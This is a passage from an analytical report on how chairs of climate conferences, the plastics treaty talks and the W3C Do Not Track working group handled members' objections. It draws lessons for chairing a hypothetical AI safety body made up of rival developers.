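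Espinosa let Bolivia speak and then answered with a general claim about consensus, which anyone could test against the next case. Al-Attiyah instead described his own patience, which Russia had no way to test. His earlier remark about Pandora's box was a better defence, because a refusal to reopen the text for anyone would have applied to every country equally. He might have done well to repeat it to Russia during the session. Had he heard Russia out before ruling, it would have had only the loss of allowances to resent. Instead it left Doha also feeling that he had brushed it aside.

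### Paris 2015

The French presidency dealt with the hardest objections before the Paris Agreement was adopted. Walker and Biedenkopf, who interviewed 31 people, mostly climate negotiators, attribute this to trust that the French had spent more than a year building. The foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, travelled constantly, and the French gave some of the most difficult negotiators roles in the talks. One of them, Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, helped the parties agree on the preamble.

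At the end of the first week the parties had to choose between working from a compilation of everyone's proposals and working from a text of compromises drafted by the French and the negotiators they had appointed. Walker and Biedenkopf take this distinction from Odell's *Chairing a WTO Negotiation* (2005). A compilation is safer for the chair because members recognise their own words, but it does little to bring them together. A chair's own compromise can speed up the talks and influence who gains from the deal, but members may reject it and turn against the chair. The parties chose the compromise text, although two months earlier developing countries had criticised a shortened draft by the chairs of a working group, and delegates had put back many of the deleted options.

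The final text then nearly failed over one word. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, called Fabius to say the United States could not accept a clause under which developed countries "shall" keep leading on emission cuts. An earlier draft had said "should", and "shall" would have required approval from a hostile Senate. The main group of developing countries did not want to go back to "should". After hurried private talks, which Chinese delegates helped to mediate, the French told the conference that overworked staff had made a typing error. The delegates accepted this without complaint, although they could not check it and had to rely on the presidency's credibility.

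Nicaragua threatened to block the agreement too. Fabius and his allies, including the South African who chaired the developing countries' group, persuaded it to hold its objections until after the adoption, when it could only voice them in a speech. The United States, by contrast, got the text it wanted. The French may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, since an agreement without the United States would have been worth much less. But a small member would still have reason to doubt the chair's impartiality.

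### Belém 2025

Colombia was a leading supporter of a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels at the 2025 conference in Belém, but the final texts did not include one. The conference's Brazilian president, André Corrêa do Lago, gavelled the main decisions through and missed a point of order from Colombia. When its delegate protested, he suspended the session for more than an hour while diplomats conferred. He then apologised, saying he had made an honest mistake and that lack of sleep and his age had probably not helped, according to TerraDaily.

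Russia objected after the apology as well. Down To Earth's *COP30* reported that the conference then adopted its remaining decisions. Corrêa do Lago had admitted a procedural error, which does a chair much less harm than admitting favouritism, and he did so while Colombia was still in the room. He did not give Colombia its roadmap, so his apology could settle only the complaint that he had failed to call on its delegate. A chair who apologises this way should avoid suggesting that the apology settles anything more.

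### A plastics chair who left

Conference presidents serve for about a year, but a chair of treaty negotiations may face the same delegates through several failed meetings. Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador chaired the UN talks on a treaty against plastic pollution, which missed their deadline at the end of 2024 and failed again in Geneva in August 2025. Governments could not agree whether to limit plastic production or focus on waste. They also disagreed about how they would make future decisions under the treaty, according to IISD's *INC-5.3*.

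Vayas resigned in October 2025, giving personal and professional reasons. The campaign group GAIA complained that the talks under him had lacked transparency and broken the trust of countries and observers, according to Interplas Insights' *INC elects new Chair of Plastics Treaty Negotiations*. GAIA wanted a strong treaty and did not get one, which may have affected its judgement. Vayas's departure is weak evidence that his conduct caused the deadlock, because the governments were so far apart that even a chair everyone trusted might have failed.

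Replacing the previous chair took more than three months of consultations. About 156 countries then met in Geneva on 7 February 2026 for a one-day session held only to elect officers. According to TerraDaily, there were three candidates, and Julio Cordano of Chile was elected after two rounds of secret voting. He won 63% of the votes after seven hours, according to OceanCare's *Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2026).

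A secret ballot lets members oppose a candidate without making an enemy of the new chair. It would work less well among three AI developers, because after a two-to-one vote the dissenter would know how both rivals had voted, even though the chair would not know who had opposed her. The developers would probably do better to agree in advance on how to replace a chair, because choosing a successor during a dispute may be as hard as settling it.

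### Which explanations fit the cases

The table compares what happened when the presidents of the five climate conferences faced opposition.

| | Talks beforehand | Who objected | What the president or conference did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | Danish text shown privately to selected countries | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Venezuela | Took note of the accord without adopting it | Over 140 countries signed up within a year |
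| Cancún 2010 | Informal meetings open to all | Bolivia | Heard the objection and declared adoption | Bolivia announced a court case |
| Doha 2012 | Private conversation with Russia before the final session | Russia, also speaking for Ukraine and Belarus | Declared adoption in quick succession | Russia protested about the decision and its treatment |
| Paris 2015 | Long outreach, then two days behind closed doors | Nicaragua | Persuaded it to wait until after adoption | Conference adopted the agreement |
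| Belém 2025 | Colombia pressed for a fossil fuel roadmap | Colombia | Missed a point of order, suspended the session and apologised | Russia complained and the session finished its business |

Monheim interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers about Copenhagen and Cancún. All said the Danish process was not transparent, while 76% called the Mexican one transparent and 87% called it inclusive. He argues that open talks beforehand make a chair harder to attack, because a country that blocks a fair process damages its own reputation. He also found that goodwill towards Espinosa led delegates to forgive procedural mistakes.

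These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The interviews he quotes date from 2011, when everyone knew which conference had failed, and people who liked the result may have remembered the process more kindly. Paris gives another reason for doubt. The French did all of the last two days' business in private and kept the main breakthroughs secret until the end, yet Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees overwhelmingly called the process transparent, perhaps meaning that they trusted the French.

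The timing of secrecy seems to matter more than the amount. The Danes began with private talks that most countries knew nothing about. The French spent a year explaining what they were doing, and then asked the delegates to let them meet in private. A chair who wants a private stage should likewise tell A, B and C in advance and get their agreement.

Espinosa could call the Cancún decision collective work because ministers from many countries had negotiated its parts and a working group chaired by a Zimbabwean had brought it to the floor. Rasmussen could not say the same of the Danish text. But about thirty leaders wrote the Copenhagen Accord, and it failed too. About ninety other heads of state and government were at the conference, and Monheim reports that they were offended at being left out. Adding authors can make things worse if it draws attention to who is missing. In a body with only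 three members, the chair has no excuse for leaving one out of the drafting.

Five of 194 countries opposed the Copenhagen Accord, which failed, and one opposed the Cancún decisions, which passed. The majorities, about 97% and 99%, are too close to explain the different outcomes. However, five objectors can support each other, while a single objector has to hold out alone. The chair of a three-member body never has such a large majority, and the other two members would be the objector's competitors, so the objector might see their support for the chair as collusion.

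Whether a president could override an objection did not depend on the objector's power. Five weaker countries stopped the Copenhagen Accord, which all the major powers backed, while al-Attiyah overrode Russia in Doha. Power may have had more effect before the president ruled, as in Paris, where a telephone call from Washington changed the treaty. A chair who concedes to strong members in private and rules against weak ones in public will look biased, even if each decision was sensible.

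Ideas that failed in Copenhagen succeeded later, which suggests that members don't simply accept good texts and reject bad ones. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* reports that the Cancún decisions put the Copenhagen Accord's provisions on cutting emissions into a UN framework, and *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* finds that the 2015 treaty also closely reflects the accord. But the Cancún package also included a climate fund and a framework for adapting to climate change. Poorer countries that disliked parts of the package would have lost both if Bolivia's objection had succeeded, which gave them a reason to support Espinosa's ruling.

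Monheim points out that Espinosa also benefited from the failure at Copenhagen. Delegates feared that a second failure would end the UN talks, and small countries worried that the great powers would then settle the matter among themselves. The Copenhagen Accord also gave Cancún a draft to build on. Power and interests changed little between the two conferences, so he concludes that better management explains much of the difference in outcome. The comparison cannot separate the effect of management from that of the fear of another failure, because both changed in the same year. Comparing Copenhagen with Paris is harder still because, as Walker and Biedenkopf acknowledge, by 2015 the United States and China had drawn closer, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and each country could set its own target.

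The cases are more useful for testing what a chair's formal powers can do. Tallberg (2009) found support for his theory in the European Union, where governments holding the rotating presidency used its procedural powers and inside information to influence who gained. France did something similar in Paris, where its officials repeatedly chose the more ambitious of two options. Denmark had the same formal powers in Copenhagen and also wanted an ambitious agreement, but the other countries refused to look at its text.

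The Danes had borrowed their strategy from the European Union. Rasmussen's predecessor, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, had won great credit for concluding the talks on EU enlargement in 2002, and Fogh Rasmussen based his approach to the climate talks largely on that success. Experts warned him that the UN was different, with a more varied membership and a history of conflict between rich and poor countries. Tallberg asks how far the EU evidence applies elsewhere, and Copenhagen suggests that it applies only where members already accept that the chair may lead. A respected executive might make the same mistake when she moves from leading her own company to chairing a body of rivals.

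A divided staff also damaged the Danish presidency at Copenhagen. Other delegations asked whether they were hearing from "Denmark no. 1 or Denmark no. 2", and a Danish organiser told Monheim that the split gave countries room to play games. Mexico's president settled the rivalry between his ministries early and put Espinosa, whose experience was in diplomacy, in charge. The environment ministry advised her on climate policy. Monheim concludes that a conference president needs expertise in the process more than prior knowledge of the subject, though this is less likely to hold for a chair who also issues technical findings.

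### What a few famous cases can support

People remember these conferences because something dramatic happened. Famous cases can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of overriding an objection, even when they correctly show that the danger is higher after secretive talks. Suppose that chairs overrode 100 objections, half after open talks and half after secretive ones, and that 5 of the open cases and 10 of the secretive ones ended badly. If researchers wrote about every bad ending but only one in five of the successes, they would study 14 open cases and 18 secretive ones. The failure rate would appear to be 36% after open talks and 56% after secretive ones, when the true rates were 10% and 20%.

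The witnesses also have a stake in how these events are told. Fabius says in his memoir that the trust he had built up saved the Paris Agreement. Many of Meilstrup's sources had taken part in the quarrel inside the Danish government.

A more serious difficulty in applying this precedent to a standing body is that the conference presidency changes hands each year. Espinosa did not have to preside over Bolivia again at the next conference, so she could use up all her goodwill on one ruling. The chair of an AI safety body who overrides developer B in March may need B to report an incident to her in April. Cancún shows that members may accept such a ruling at the time, but it does not show that the overruled member would keep confiding in the chair.

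A chair who expects to stay could take a less damaging course, modeled on Copenhagen. If B will not accept a text, she can record that A and C support it and leave it open for B to sign later. A and C would then be bound by their own choice, and B could not accuse her of speaking in its name. This works for commitments that are useful even when one member stays out, such as a common format for incident reports, but not for a pause that A will observe only if B does.

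## Chairs of industry bodies with rival members

Unlike the president of a climate conference, the chair of an industry body normally has to keep working with the members she overrules. In July 2013, the two chairs of a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, rejected a proposal from the advertising industry. The industry's main alliance withdrew two months later. Members argued about the ruling on a public mailing list, so much of the dispute is preserved in messages written before anyone knew the outcome.

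The W3C group was trying to decide what "Do Not Track" should mean. A user who turns it on in a browser sends websites a signal asking them not to track her, but the signal does not block tracking. Doty (2020), in *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, describes it as expressive rather than self-enforcing, so it depends on the companies that receive it to comply. A safety body that asks developers to hold their releases also depends on them to comply. Doty was the group's W3C staff contact, so he writes partly as a participant.

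### A chair from outside

Browser makers, advertisers, publishers, privacy groups, academics and regulators took part. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, interviewed six people about how the group worked. Much of the criticism they quote comes from one interviewee, Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and privacy advocate. Large companies paid a fee of more than $68,000, while experts invited by the chairs paid nothing. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations, attended alongside its member associations and several of their member companies. Mayer thought the advertisers brought so many people to make it hard for the group to agree on anything they disliked.

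The first two chairs worked for technology companies, Matthias Schunter for IBM and later Intel, and Aleecia McDonald for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In October 2012 the DAA complained to W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, that W3C was built to settle technical questions, not public policy. Jaffe assured the alliance that bringing in Peter Swire would give the process legitimacy, according to the DAA's later withdrawal letter, which Swire (2013) reproduced with his reply.

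Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, replaced McDonald that November. MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013) describes him as an experienced negotiator who W3C hoped could forge an agreement. He did not work for a browser maker or an advertiser, and he began by meeting the leaders of each DAA member association individually. But the members had not chosen him, and one participant told Tene and Hughes that W3C gave them a name without ever explaining whom else it had considered.

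Swire also understood the job differently from his predecessor, McDonald, under whom the chair was "a first among equals", as one participant recalled. Swire wanted to push the group towards a decision, and he had reason to. By early 2014 it had held 105 conference calls, most about 90 minutes long, without agreeing on a definition of "tracking". Members could reopen old issues almost at will. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, argued that endless talk suited the advertisers because they could keep tracking people in the meantime. Tene and Hughes caution that the industry was not a single bloc, and that some companies worried more about rivals using the standard against them than about the privacy groups.

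### Criteria that nobody formally adopted

At a meeting near Boston in February 2013, Swire proposed five criteria for the finished product. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), in which the two chairs later set out their reasons, lists them:

1. It should be a W3C standard.
2. It should be consistent with the group's charter.
3. It should change existing practice significantly.
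4. People should be able to explain why turning on the signal reduces tracking.
5. Companies should adopt it.

Hardly anyone objected to the list, but the group never formally adopted it. Five months later the chairs gave it significant weight when they judged the rival texts. Swire did part of what a careful chair should do by stating his criteria long before he had to apply them to a particular proposal. He could also have asked the group for a formal decision on the criteria in February, when no member knew which text would fail. By July the losing side had good reason to say that it had never agreed to them.

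The list also left out what to do when two criteria conflict. Companies are harder to persuade to adopt a standard that requires them to change a lot, so the third and fifth criteria conflicted throughout the dispute. The chair of an AI body that promises both "meaningful" and "workable" standards faces the same choice, and someone will see whichever goal she puts first as her own preference.

### The deal that fell apart

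Privacy groups wanted companies to collect less data about people who turned on the signal. Many advertisers were prepared to stop using the data to target advertisements but wanted to keep collecting it. They said they needed detailed browsing records to catch fraud, to prove that they had delivered the advertisements clients paid for, and to satisfy auditors. One of them thought that satisfying auditors could take up to seven years. The privacy groups replied that companies would still hold the records, and only internal controls would keep marketing staff away from them.

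One possible compromise was to sort people into large groups with similar interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and Stanford participants had suggested a minimum of 1,024 people per group, so that an advertiser could reach people interested in buying a car without being able to pick out any one of them. Advertisers liked the idea but still wanted to give each browser a unique identifier to work out which group it belonged in, and privacy advocates objected to the identifier itself.

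A deal seemed closer in April. Swire circulated a one-page framework and told members that the DAA had suggested parts of it. Under W3C's *Draft Framework for DNT Discussions Leading Up to Face-to-Face* (2013), outside companies that track people across websites would stop collecting tracking data from anyone who turned on the signal, except for a narrow set of uses. Companies that ignored the signal would also break the DAA's own code. In return, browsers would leave the signal off unless the user turned it on. IAPP reported that privacy groups called the framework a DAA proposal, while Swire called it a basis for discussion. In May the whole group, including the DAA, agreed that it had made enough progress to keep working towards an end-of-July deadline.

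The advertisers' interests then changed. Nobody had found a reliable way to ensure that only users, and not antivirus programs or Wi-Fi routers, turned on the signal. On 3 July Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the DAA's member associations, said his members were already receiving it from 20–25% of users and expected the share to approach 50% soon. Shane Wiley of Yahoo said many technical experts predicted more than 50%, and possibly more than 80%. Zaneis said the industry's earlier idea, to treat the signal as an opt-out, was "no longer tenable". By then the DAA had submitted its own proposal, which he described as closer to "data hygiene".

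This matters for judging the chairs, because the advertisers had moved away from the April deal before anyone ruled against them. Better chairing might have kept them participating for longer, but it would not have reduced the number of people sending the signal.

### Choosing between the chair's draft and a member's

Earlier drafts had listed several options wherever members disagreed. In June Swire replaced them with a draft, prepared with W3C staff, that had one option for each point, and the dispute then moved quickly.

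| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Swire circulated the June Draft |
| 19 June | On a conference call, no alternative to the chair's plan won majority support |
| 26 June | Changes were due, and the DAA submitted its proposal |
| 2 July | Swire asked members to prepare comments on which text to use as the base |
| 12 July | Objections to either text were due |
| 15 July | The chairs rejected the DAA's proposal |
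| 16 July | The chairs published their full reasons |
| Late August | Swire resigned to join a government review of surveillance |
| 17 September | The DAA left the group |

Mayer (2013), in *Re: Did the "June Draft" get a vote?*, protested that the group had not ratified the new process and that competing plans had received only a morning's notice. Roessler (2013), a member of W3C's staff, answered that the chair had the right to decide how to organise the group's work. He quoted Swire's summary of the call, in which Swire reasoned that none of the alternatives had majority support and so none had more support than W3C's own plan.

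Swire's reasoning put the burden of proof on everyone else. For example, if four of ten members want one plan, three want another and three want the chair's, no plan has a majority. But if the chair's plan takes effect whenever no other plan gets a majority, it wins with three votes. A chair may need such a default to get anything done, but she should tell members about it in advance and should not later describe the plan as their choice.

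The decision in July had a similar problem. The two chairs had to choose between a text written by one of them, Swire, and a text from a member. Even if they judged fairly, the member could say that Swire had been a judge in his own case. According to Tene and Hughes, W3C's process assigned drafting to designated editors and did not authorise the chairs to write a compromise. They also argue that a large group cannot finish unless somebody produces a draft, and in two processes run by American regulators the organiser did so. The chair of a safety body could avoid this problem by either writing the draft or ruling on it, and leaving the other job to someone else.

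The timetable made suspicion easier. Four days before objections were due, Mayer offered to meet what he called a "100 hour deadline" but said he could not write a useful opinion while the proposed decision remained ambiguous. The chairs received 27 comments, according to Public Citizen's *World Wide Web Consortium Tracking Protection Working Group Text*. Objections closed on a Friday, and Swire issued the decision the following Monday evening, saying that for that night the document would speak for itself.

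The fuller explanation followed the next morning. Swire told the group that it ran to 34 pages with 121 endnotes. According to W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*, the chairs had found the DAA's proposal "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus". Computerworld reported that the chairs thought the proposal protected privacy less well than the advertisers' own earlier initiatives, and said they would not revisit the choices they had rejected.

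Few chairs explain a ruling in such detail. But the ruling came three days after the last objection, which could lead the losing side to think the chairs had already decided. The chairs could answer that suspicion better than most, because they had been hearing the same arguments for months. They might have made this clear by publishing a provisional view before the deadline, and members could then have argued against their actual reasons.

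### How a chair finds consensus without counting votes

W3C groups decide by consensus. Like Patricia Espinosa at Cancún, W3C told the public that consensus does not mean unanimity. Its rules treat a majority vote as a last resort and leave the chairs to determine and record the consensus. This gives chairs a good deal of power in a group that never votes.

One method is to ask people to hum in response to a question. At the 2011 workshop that led to the group, participants considered broad, narrow and intermediate definitions of tracking. They split fairly evenly when asked which they preferred to start with. When asked which they could not accept even as a starting point, some objected to the broad definition and some to the narrow one, but nobody objected to the intermediate one, which gave them a way forward.

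Humming is quick and lets people express an opinion without committing their employers, but it is much less suitable for deciding who loses money. One participant complained to Tene and Hughes that, with billions of dollars at stake, the group was trying to settle matters by who hummed louder. People who don't object to a starting point also may not accept where it leads, and two years later the group was still arguing about the same definition.

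The chairs applied the idea behind the second question to their ruling. Alan Chapell, who represented a consulting firm, asked why they had called it a group decision when nobody had counted votes. Roessler replied by quoting W3C's rules: "Groups should favor proposals that create the weakest objections." Under the rules, a group should choose such a proposal over one that most members support but a few strongly oppose. The group should also move on once the chair believes it has considered the dissenters' legitimate concerns as far as is reasonable.

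In an invented example of how this differs from voting, developers A, B and C rate their objections to three drafts of a reporting standard from 0 (none) to 10 (cannot accept it).

| | A | B | C | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's draft | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| B's draft | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Chair's draft | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

B's draft would win a vote because B and C both prefer it to the other two drafts. If the chair instead compares the strongest objection to each draft and picks the draft where that objection is mildest, her own draft wins, although it is nobody's favourite. In a body of three, this method protects each member from being overruled by the other two.

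It also rewards exaggeration. If A claims that its objection to the chair's draft is 10 instead of 5, the strongest objections become 8, 9 and 10, and A's own draft wins. So the chair can't take members' word for how strongly they object. She has to judge whether their reasons are good, and the result depends on her judgement rather than on a rule that members can check.

The advertisers attacked this point. Zaneis asked how objections could be "weak" when they came from nearly all the companies that W3C expected to adopt the standard, and those companies said the June Draft could not be implemented. The question was a good one, because the group's charter listed industry compliance among its measures of success, and adoption was the fifth of Swire's own criteria. A chair might reasonably discount such claims, since a company that dislikes a rule has a motive to call it unworkable. But an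 objection from a company that must carry out a standard is also evidence that the standard may have no effect, even if the company's reasons are poor.

Members had heard other definitions of consensus too. Mayer recalled the chairs saying early on that a decision needed agreement from at least three broad groups, namely the companies that tracked users, the browser makers and user advocates. Later the group sometimes took online polls in which supporters typed "+1" and opponents "-1", which suggests that a simple majority was enough. The June Draft had no consensus under the three-group definition, but it could win under the rule that Roessler quoted, even though nearly everyone disliked it. When members remember different rules, they can accuse a chair of cheating whichever one she applies.

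W3C called the ruling a group decision, which attributed it to the members who had just argued against it. A more candid label would have helped. A chair with the power to decide can say that the decision was hers, cite the rule that allows it and record who disagreed, which gives the overruled member one less reason for resentment.

### Critics on both sides with the same complaint

At W3C, two people with opposing interests, Mayer and a senior scientist at Adobe, both objected to how the chairs were making decisions. Mayer wanted stricter privacy rules than the advertisers did. Complaints from both sides are usually weak evidence about a chair, but these two made the same complaint and had no shared interest in the outcome that would explain it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of a real fault.

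The Adobe scientist, Fielding (2013), gives the most useful account because he agreed with the result. He wrote that he too would pick the June Draft if he had to choose between the two texts. But he complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the advertisers' proposal and not those to the June Draft. Adobe had objected to the draft's definition of tracking, and he found this objection mentioned only indirectly, in a footnote that missed the point. He also said that the chairs had repeatedly kept the group from discussing the definition, even though the group needed one to know what the user was trying to turn off.

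The chairs explained at length why one text was worse, but one accurate sentence about Adobe's point would have helped Fielding more than another page about the DAA's. Before ruling, the chair of a three-member body can send each member a summary of its argument and ask whether she has understood it.

The choice between two texts also left out people who wanted neither. In *RE: Explanatory Memorandum*, a member who accepted that the advertisers' proposal was not ready asked why the June Draft should be the base if industry and advocates both disagreed with it. A base text is only a starting point for amendments, and the chairs planned to consider other changes to it, which partly answers the objection. But the chairs had also barred members from reopening what the chairs had rejected, and Fielding wrote to ask how much that covered. The chairs seem to have defended the ruling as a modest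 procedural step, but treated it as final when members tried to go back.

The privacy groups had another grievance. The chairs had written in their memorandum that the decision would help the group assess by the end of July whether to continue. On 30 July Chester (2013), who led a privacy group, wrote that his side had been misled about a "go/no go" discussion due that month, and he asked for a formal inquiry. His complaint seems partly justified, given the memorandum. A chair who persuades members to be patient by promising a later review must hold it, even if she thinks she knows the answer.

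Very little of this concerned Swire's personal neutrality. The DAA accused him of discarding established procedure to impose his own way forward, not of having ties to its opponents. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that many people on both sides wondered what special legitimacy the chairs had to make rules for web browsers. An outsider with no stake in the result can answer the charge of bias, but she also needs a source of authority, such as a written grant of power from the members. Without one, her independence can even count against her, because no member feels that she is there on its behalf.

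### Nobody independent to appeal to

An unhappy member at W3C could complain to the chairs, the staff or the chief executive. Swire later wrote that the procedure for the July decision came directly from his close discussions with W3C staff. Roessler, who defended the procedure on the mailing list, was on that staff. In its letter, the DAA claimed that Jaffe had told participants he did not intend to revisit what happened before July. Its wider complaint was that nobody had explained how the chairs reached their decision.

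Swire maintained that the group had set up the mechanism before he arrived. The memorandum partly supports him, since it records that the group had used the same decision policy in September 2012. He may well have been right about the rules, but the people who told the advertisers so had either designed the procedure or managed those who did. Support from a chair's colleagues does little to reassure a member that already distrusts the chair.

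A reviewer who had no part in the decision could have heard an appeal without judging which text was better. The reviewer would only have needed to check whether the chairs had followed the published rules, considered each objection and given members the required notice. W3C would first have needed one clear set of rules. Mayer had complained that the rules seemed to depend on the date and on whom one asked.

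The timing of an appeal should depend on how much damage a mistaken ruling would do. Members can keep editing a draft while someone reviews how the chairs chose it, because they can always switch to another draft. A safety body can't take back a published finding, so it could give B a few days to appeal before publication, unless the danger is urgent. The appeal period has to be short and the grounds narrow, or companies will learn to use appeals to delay decisions they expect to lose, as the advertisers allegedly did with repeated discussion.

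### Leaving as an answer to a ruling

On 17 September Lou Mastria, who ran the DAA, wrote to Jaffe that the alliance was leaving because it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. He complained that Swire had rejected its proposals "out of hand". He also quoted Mayer on the absence of a fair process and cited Fielding as a critic of the chairs' "dictatorial approach", though neither had supported the DAA's proposal. A member that wants to leave can use other people's complaints about procedure for its own purposes.

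Swire, who had already resigned, replied on the mailing list about four hours later. He listed seven occasions on which the group had worked on the DAA's ideas, including the February meeting, months of conference calls and the April framework, which the DAA's own lawyer had presented. He did not call the DAA dishonest. Privacy advocates, he added, had complained that the advertisers' proposals took up too much of the group's time. He admitted, without giving specifics, that he could have done better on procedure, but said that people who lose on substance often blame the procedure. He also wrote that he no longer saw a way to reach a standard that both sides would support.

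His list is a good answer to the "out of hand" charge, because anyone could check it against the public record. It does not answer Fielding's narrower point about the objections to the June Draft. The DAA's criticism of W3C also began before the ruling, since it had made a similar complaint before Swire was appointed. Swire had left by September, so the alliance can't have withdrawn simply to get away from him.

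The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) gave up little by leaving the W3C's Do Not Track working group. It already ran its own opt-out programme and planned its own forum on browser signals for 10 October, Pfeifle reported. Some of the associations on its board stayed in the W3C group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, so advertisers could denounce the process and still take part in it. The standard was voluntary, and the W3C could not penalise a company that ignored it.

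Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had worked on Do Not Track, said that the prospect of a federal law brought advertisers into the talks. When no law came, he argued, the long talks helped them by creating the illusion of self-regulation, according to Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*. American regulators had supported Do Not Track from early on, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had addressed the group in person. But this support did not commit the government to act if the talks failed.

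A simple example shows how the two pressures worked together. Suppose that honouring the signal costs advertisers 1 for every percentage point of users who send it, and that a law would cost them 100. If refusing raises the chance of a law by 30 percentage points, it costs them 30 on average. They will honour the signal when 20% of users send it, at a cost of 20, but not when 50% do. If refusing raises the chance of a law by only 10 points, it costs them 10 on average, and they will not honour the signal even when 20% of users send it.

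The chair's conduct can indirectly affect this calculation. If the advertisers leave a process that everyone considers fair, legislators may blame them and be more willing to pass a law. If the advertisers can point to a chair who seems to have ignored the rules, legislators may put some of the blame on her instead. Suppose this cuts the added risk of a law from 30 points to 15. At a 20% signal rate, advertisers would then leave, though they would have stayed under a more careful chair. At 50%, they would leave under either chair. By Zaneis's figures, W3C was moving from the first situation to the second while Swire was chair, which is a reason not to attribute the exit mainly to his mistakes.

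Browser makers had another kind of power over the advertisers. In an interview with AdExchanger, Mayer argued that browser technology had shifted leverage towards consumers, who might get good privacy without any agreement. If such pressure is real, a chair can use it without making threats, by making sure each member knows what is likely to happen if the talks fail. In the AI body, large customers that require membership, or a regulator that would inspect B more closely if it left, could give B a much stronger reason to stay after an adverse finding than the chair's good manners would.

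### Rivals inside the same industry

The members were also competing with each other. Chapell objected that the draft favoured "first parties", the websites that people visit deliberately, over the "third parties" that place advertisements on them. He predicted that it would reduce competition and lead companies to collect more data tied to people's real identities. He had an interest in saying so, but a rule that bans tracking across websites does hurt a small advertising network much more than a company with hundreds of millions of users logged in to its own site.

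A chair can therefore be neutral between industry and its critics and still make decisions that help some companies more than their rivals. Before ruling, the chair of a safety body should estimate what the decision would cost each member and include the estimate in her reasons. If the W3C chairs had published such an estimate, the advertisers would have found it harder to claim that W3C ignored those who had to implement the standard.

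Agreements between competitors can also cause legal trouble. Doty devotes a chapter to an antitrust concern that arose over a Do Not Track compromise in spring 2013, and uses it to examine how transparency affects the legitimacy of such talks. Companies that jointly restrict what they do may be protecting the public or protecting themselves from a rival. An open record helps others tell which, but it also makes negotiators less willing to explore concessions.

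### What the group did next

Consumer Watchdog reported that Jaffe promised W3C would continue with "renewed momentum" and name a new co-chair, and IAPP soon described the group as having two new leaders, Brookman and Cargill. The DAA continued its opposition after leaving, and in June 2014 it asked W3C to abandon the work altogether, according to Associations Now (2014). A member that walks out may keep fighting the body from outside, where the chair has even less influence over it.

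The Do Not Track group eventually stopped trying to impose a single definition. According to a later IAPP article, it changed the technical standard to support several sets of rules and let a website signal which of them it followed. The EFF wrote a strict set and built it into Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that can block companies that do not promise to comply. With several sets of rules allowed, a chair no longer had to decide which side's definition should win, but by then support for Do Not Track had faded and many more people were blocking advertisements.

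An AI body whose members could not agree on one safety standard might similarly have each developer declare, in a common format, which rules it follows. Customers and insurers could treat the companies differently based on these declarations, and the chair would have to judge only whether each one was accurate. This approach would not help with a pause, which one developer will observe only if another does.

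## Private meetings, draft texts and back channels

Much of the W3C dispute took place on a public mailing list, where competitors could see any concession a company made. Most chairs instead do much of their brokering in private, where a member can say what it might accept without committing itself. Members who were not present then have to trust the chair's account of what happened.

### Talking to one member at a time

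The other members usually know when the chair is holding a caucus with B, but not what the two say to each other. In the caucus, she can ask B which of its demands it really needs, or tell it bluntly that it is going to lose an argument. She loses their trust if she tells A something different and the two companies later compare what she said.

In shuttle mediation, each developer hears the other's position only in the chair's words, so it will blame the chair for any misunderstanding. Fey and Ramsay's model gives a reason to doubt that carrying messages adds much by itself, though this practice can keep talks going when executives refuse to meet.

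At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, the chair of a negotiation may meet delegations one at a time in what diplomats call "confessionals", where each says in confidence how far it could move. Everyone knows these meetings happen, and a chair who offers one to every delegation avoids the charge of favouritism. The trouble may start when the chair writes a text. If a delegation admitted it could accept a 20% cut in its tariffs, the draft may use 20% as the starting point, and the delegation will then admit less next time.

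If the chair calls private meetings only when something has gone wrong, developer A can infer from developer B's meeting that B has a problem. A safety body could avoid this by holding the meetings on a fixed timetable, for example by having the chair see each developer alone on the first Monday of every month.

### Small groups and draft texts

The WTO's "Green Room", named after a conference room at its Geneva headquarters, is a meeting of perhaps 20 to 40 delegations that try to settle a deal the whole membership can then accept. The other delegations usually know about the meeting, and many poorer countries have resented being left out. A chair can also ask a few delegates, called "friends of the chair", to sound out the others or solve one problem. The members will judge her by whom she picks. In a body of three developers, choosing friends from only two would leave out a single company,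 so she would do better to choose one engineer from each or recruit from outside.

Diplomats use unsigned papers, or "non-papers", to test ideas they can still disown. Only the recipients know that a non-paper exists, and they may not know who else has it. A leak can therefore make an ordinary draft look like a plot, as happened to the Danish text during the Copenhagen conference.

At Camp David in 1978, President Carter's team wrote a single draft agreement and took it to the Egyptians and the Israelis separately. The team asked each side what was wrong with the text, rewrote it and came back, producing more than twenty drafts in thirteen days by the usual count. Neither side had to concede anything to the other along the way, and each had to decide only at the end whether the whole package was better than no agreement. Carter could also offer both countries American support, which no chair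 of an industry body can match.

When the chair revises a draft text, only she knows why each word changed. If one developer sees draft 9 while a rival sees draft 10, the first will suspect that the rival got something extra. The chair can number the drafts, send each one to all members at the same time, and attach a list of changes with her reasons.

### Dinners, retreats and unofficial experts

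At a dinner or a retreat, executives can talk without an agenda and get to know people they otherwise meet only as opponents. Nobody keeps a record of what the guests say, so a member the chair did not invite may suspect a deal even if they discussed no business. Rival executives who do discuss business without a lawyer present also run a legal risk.

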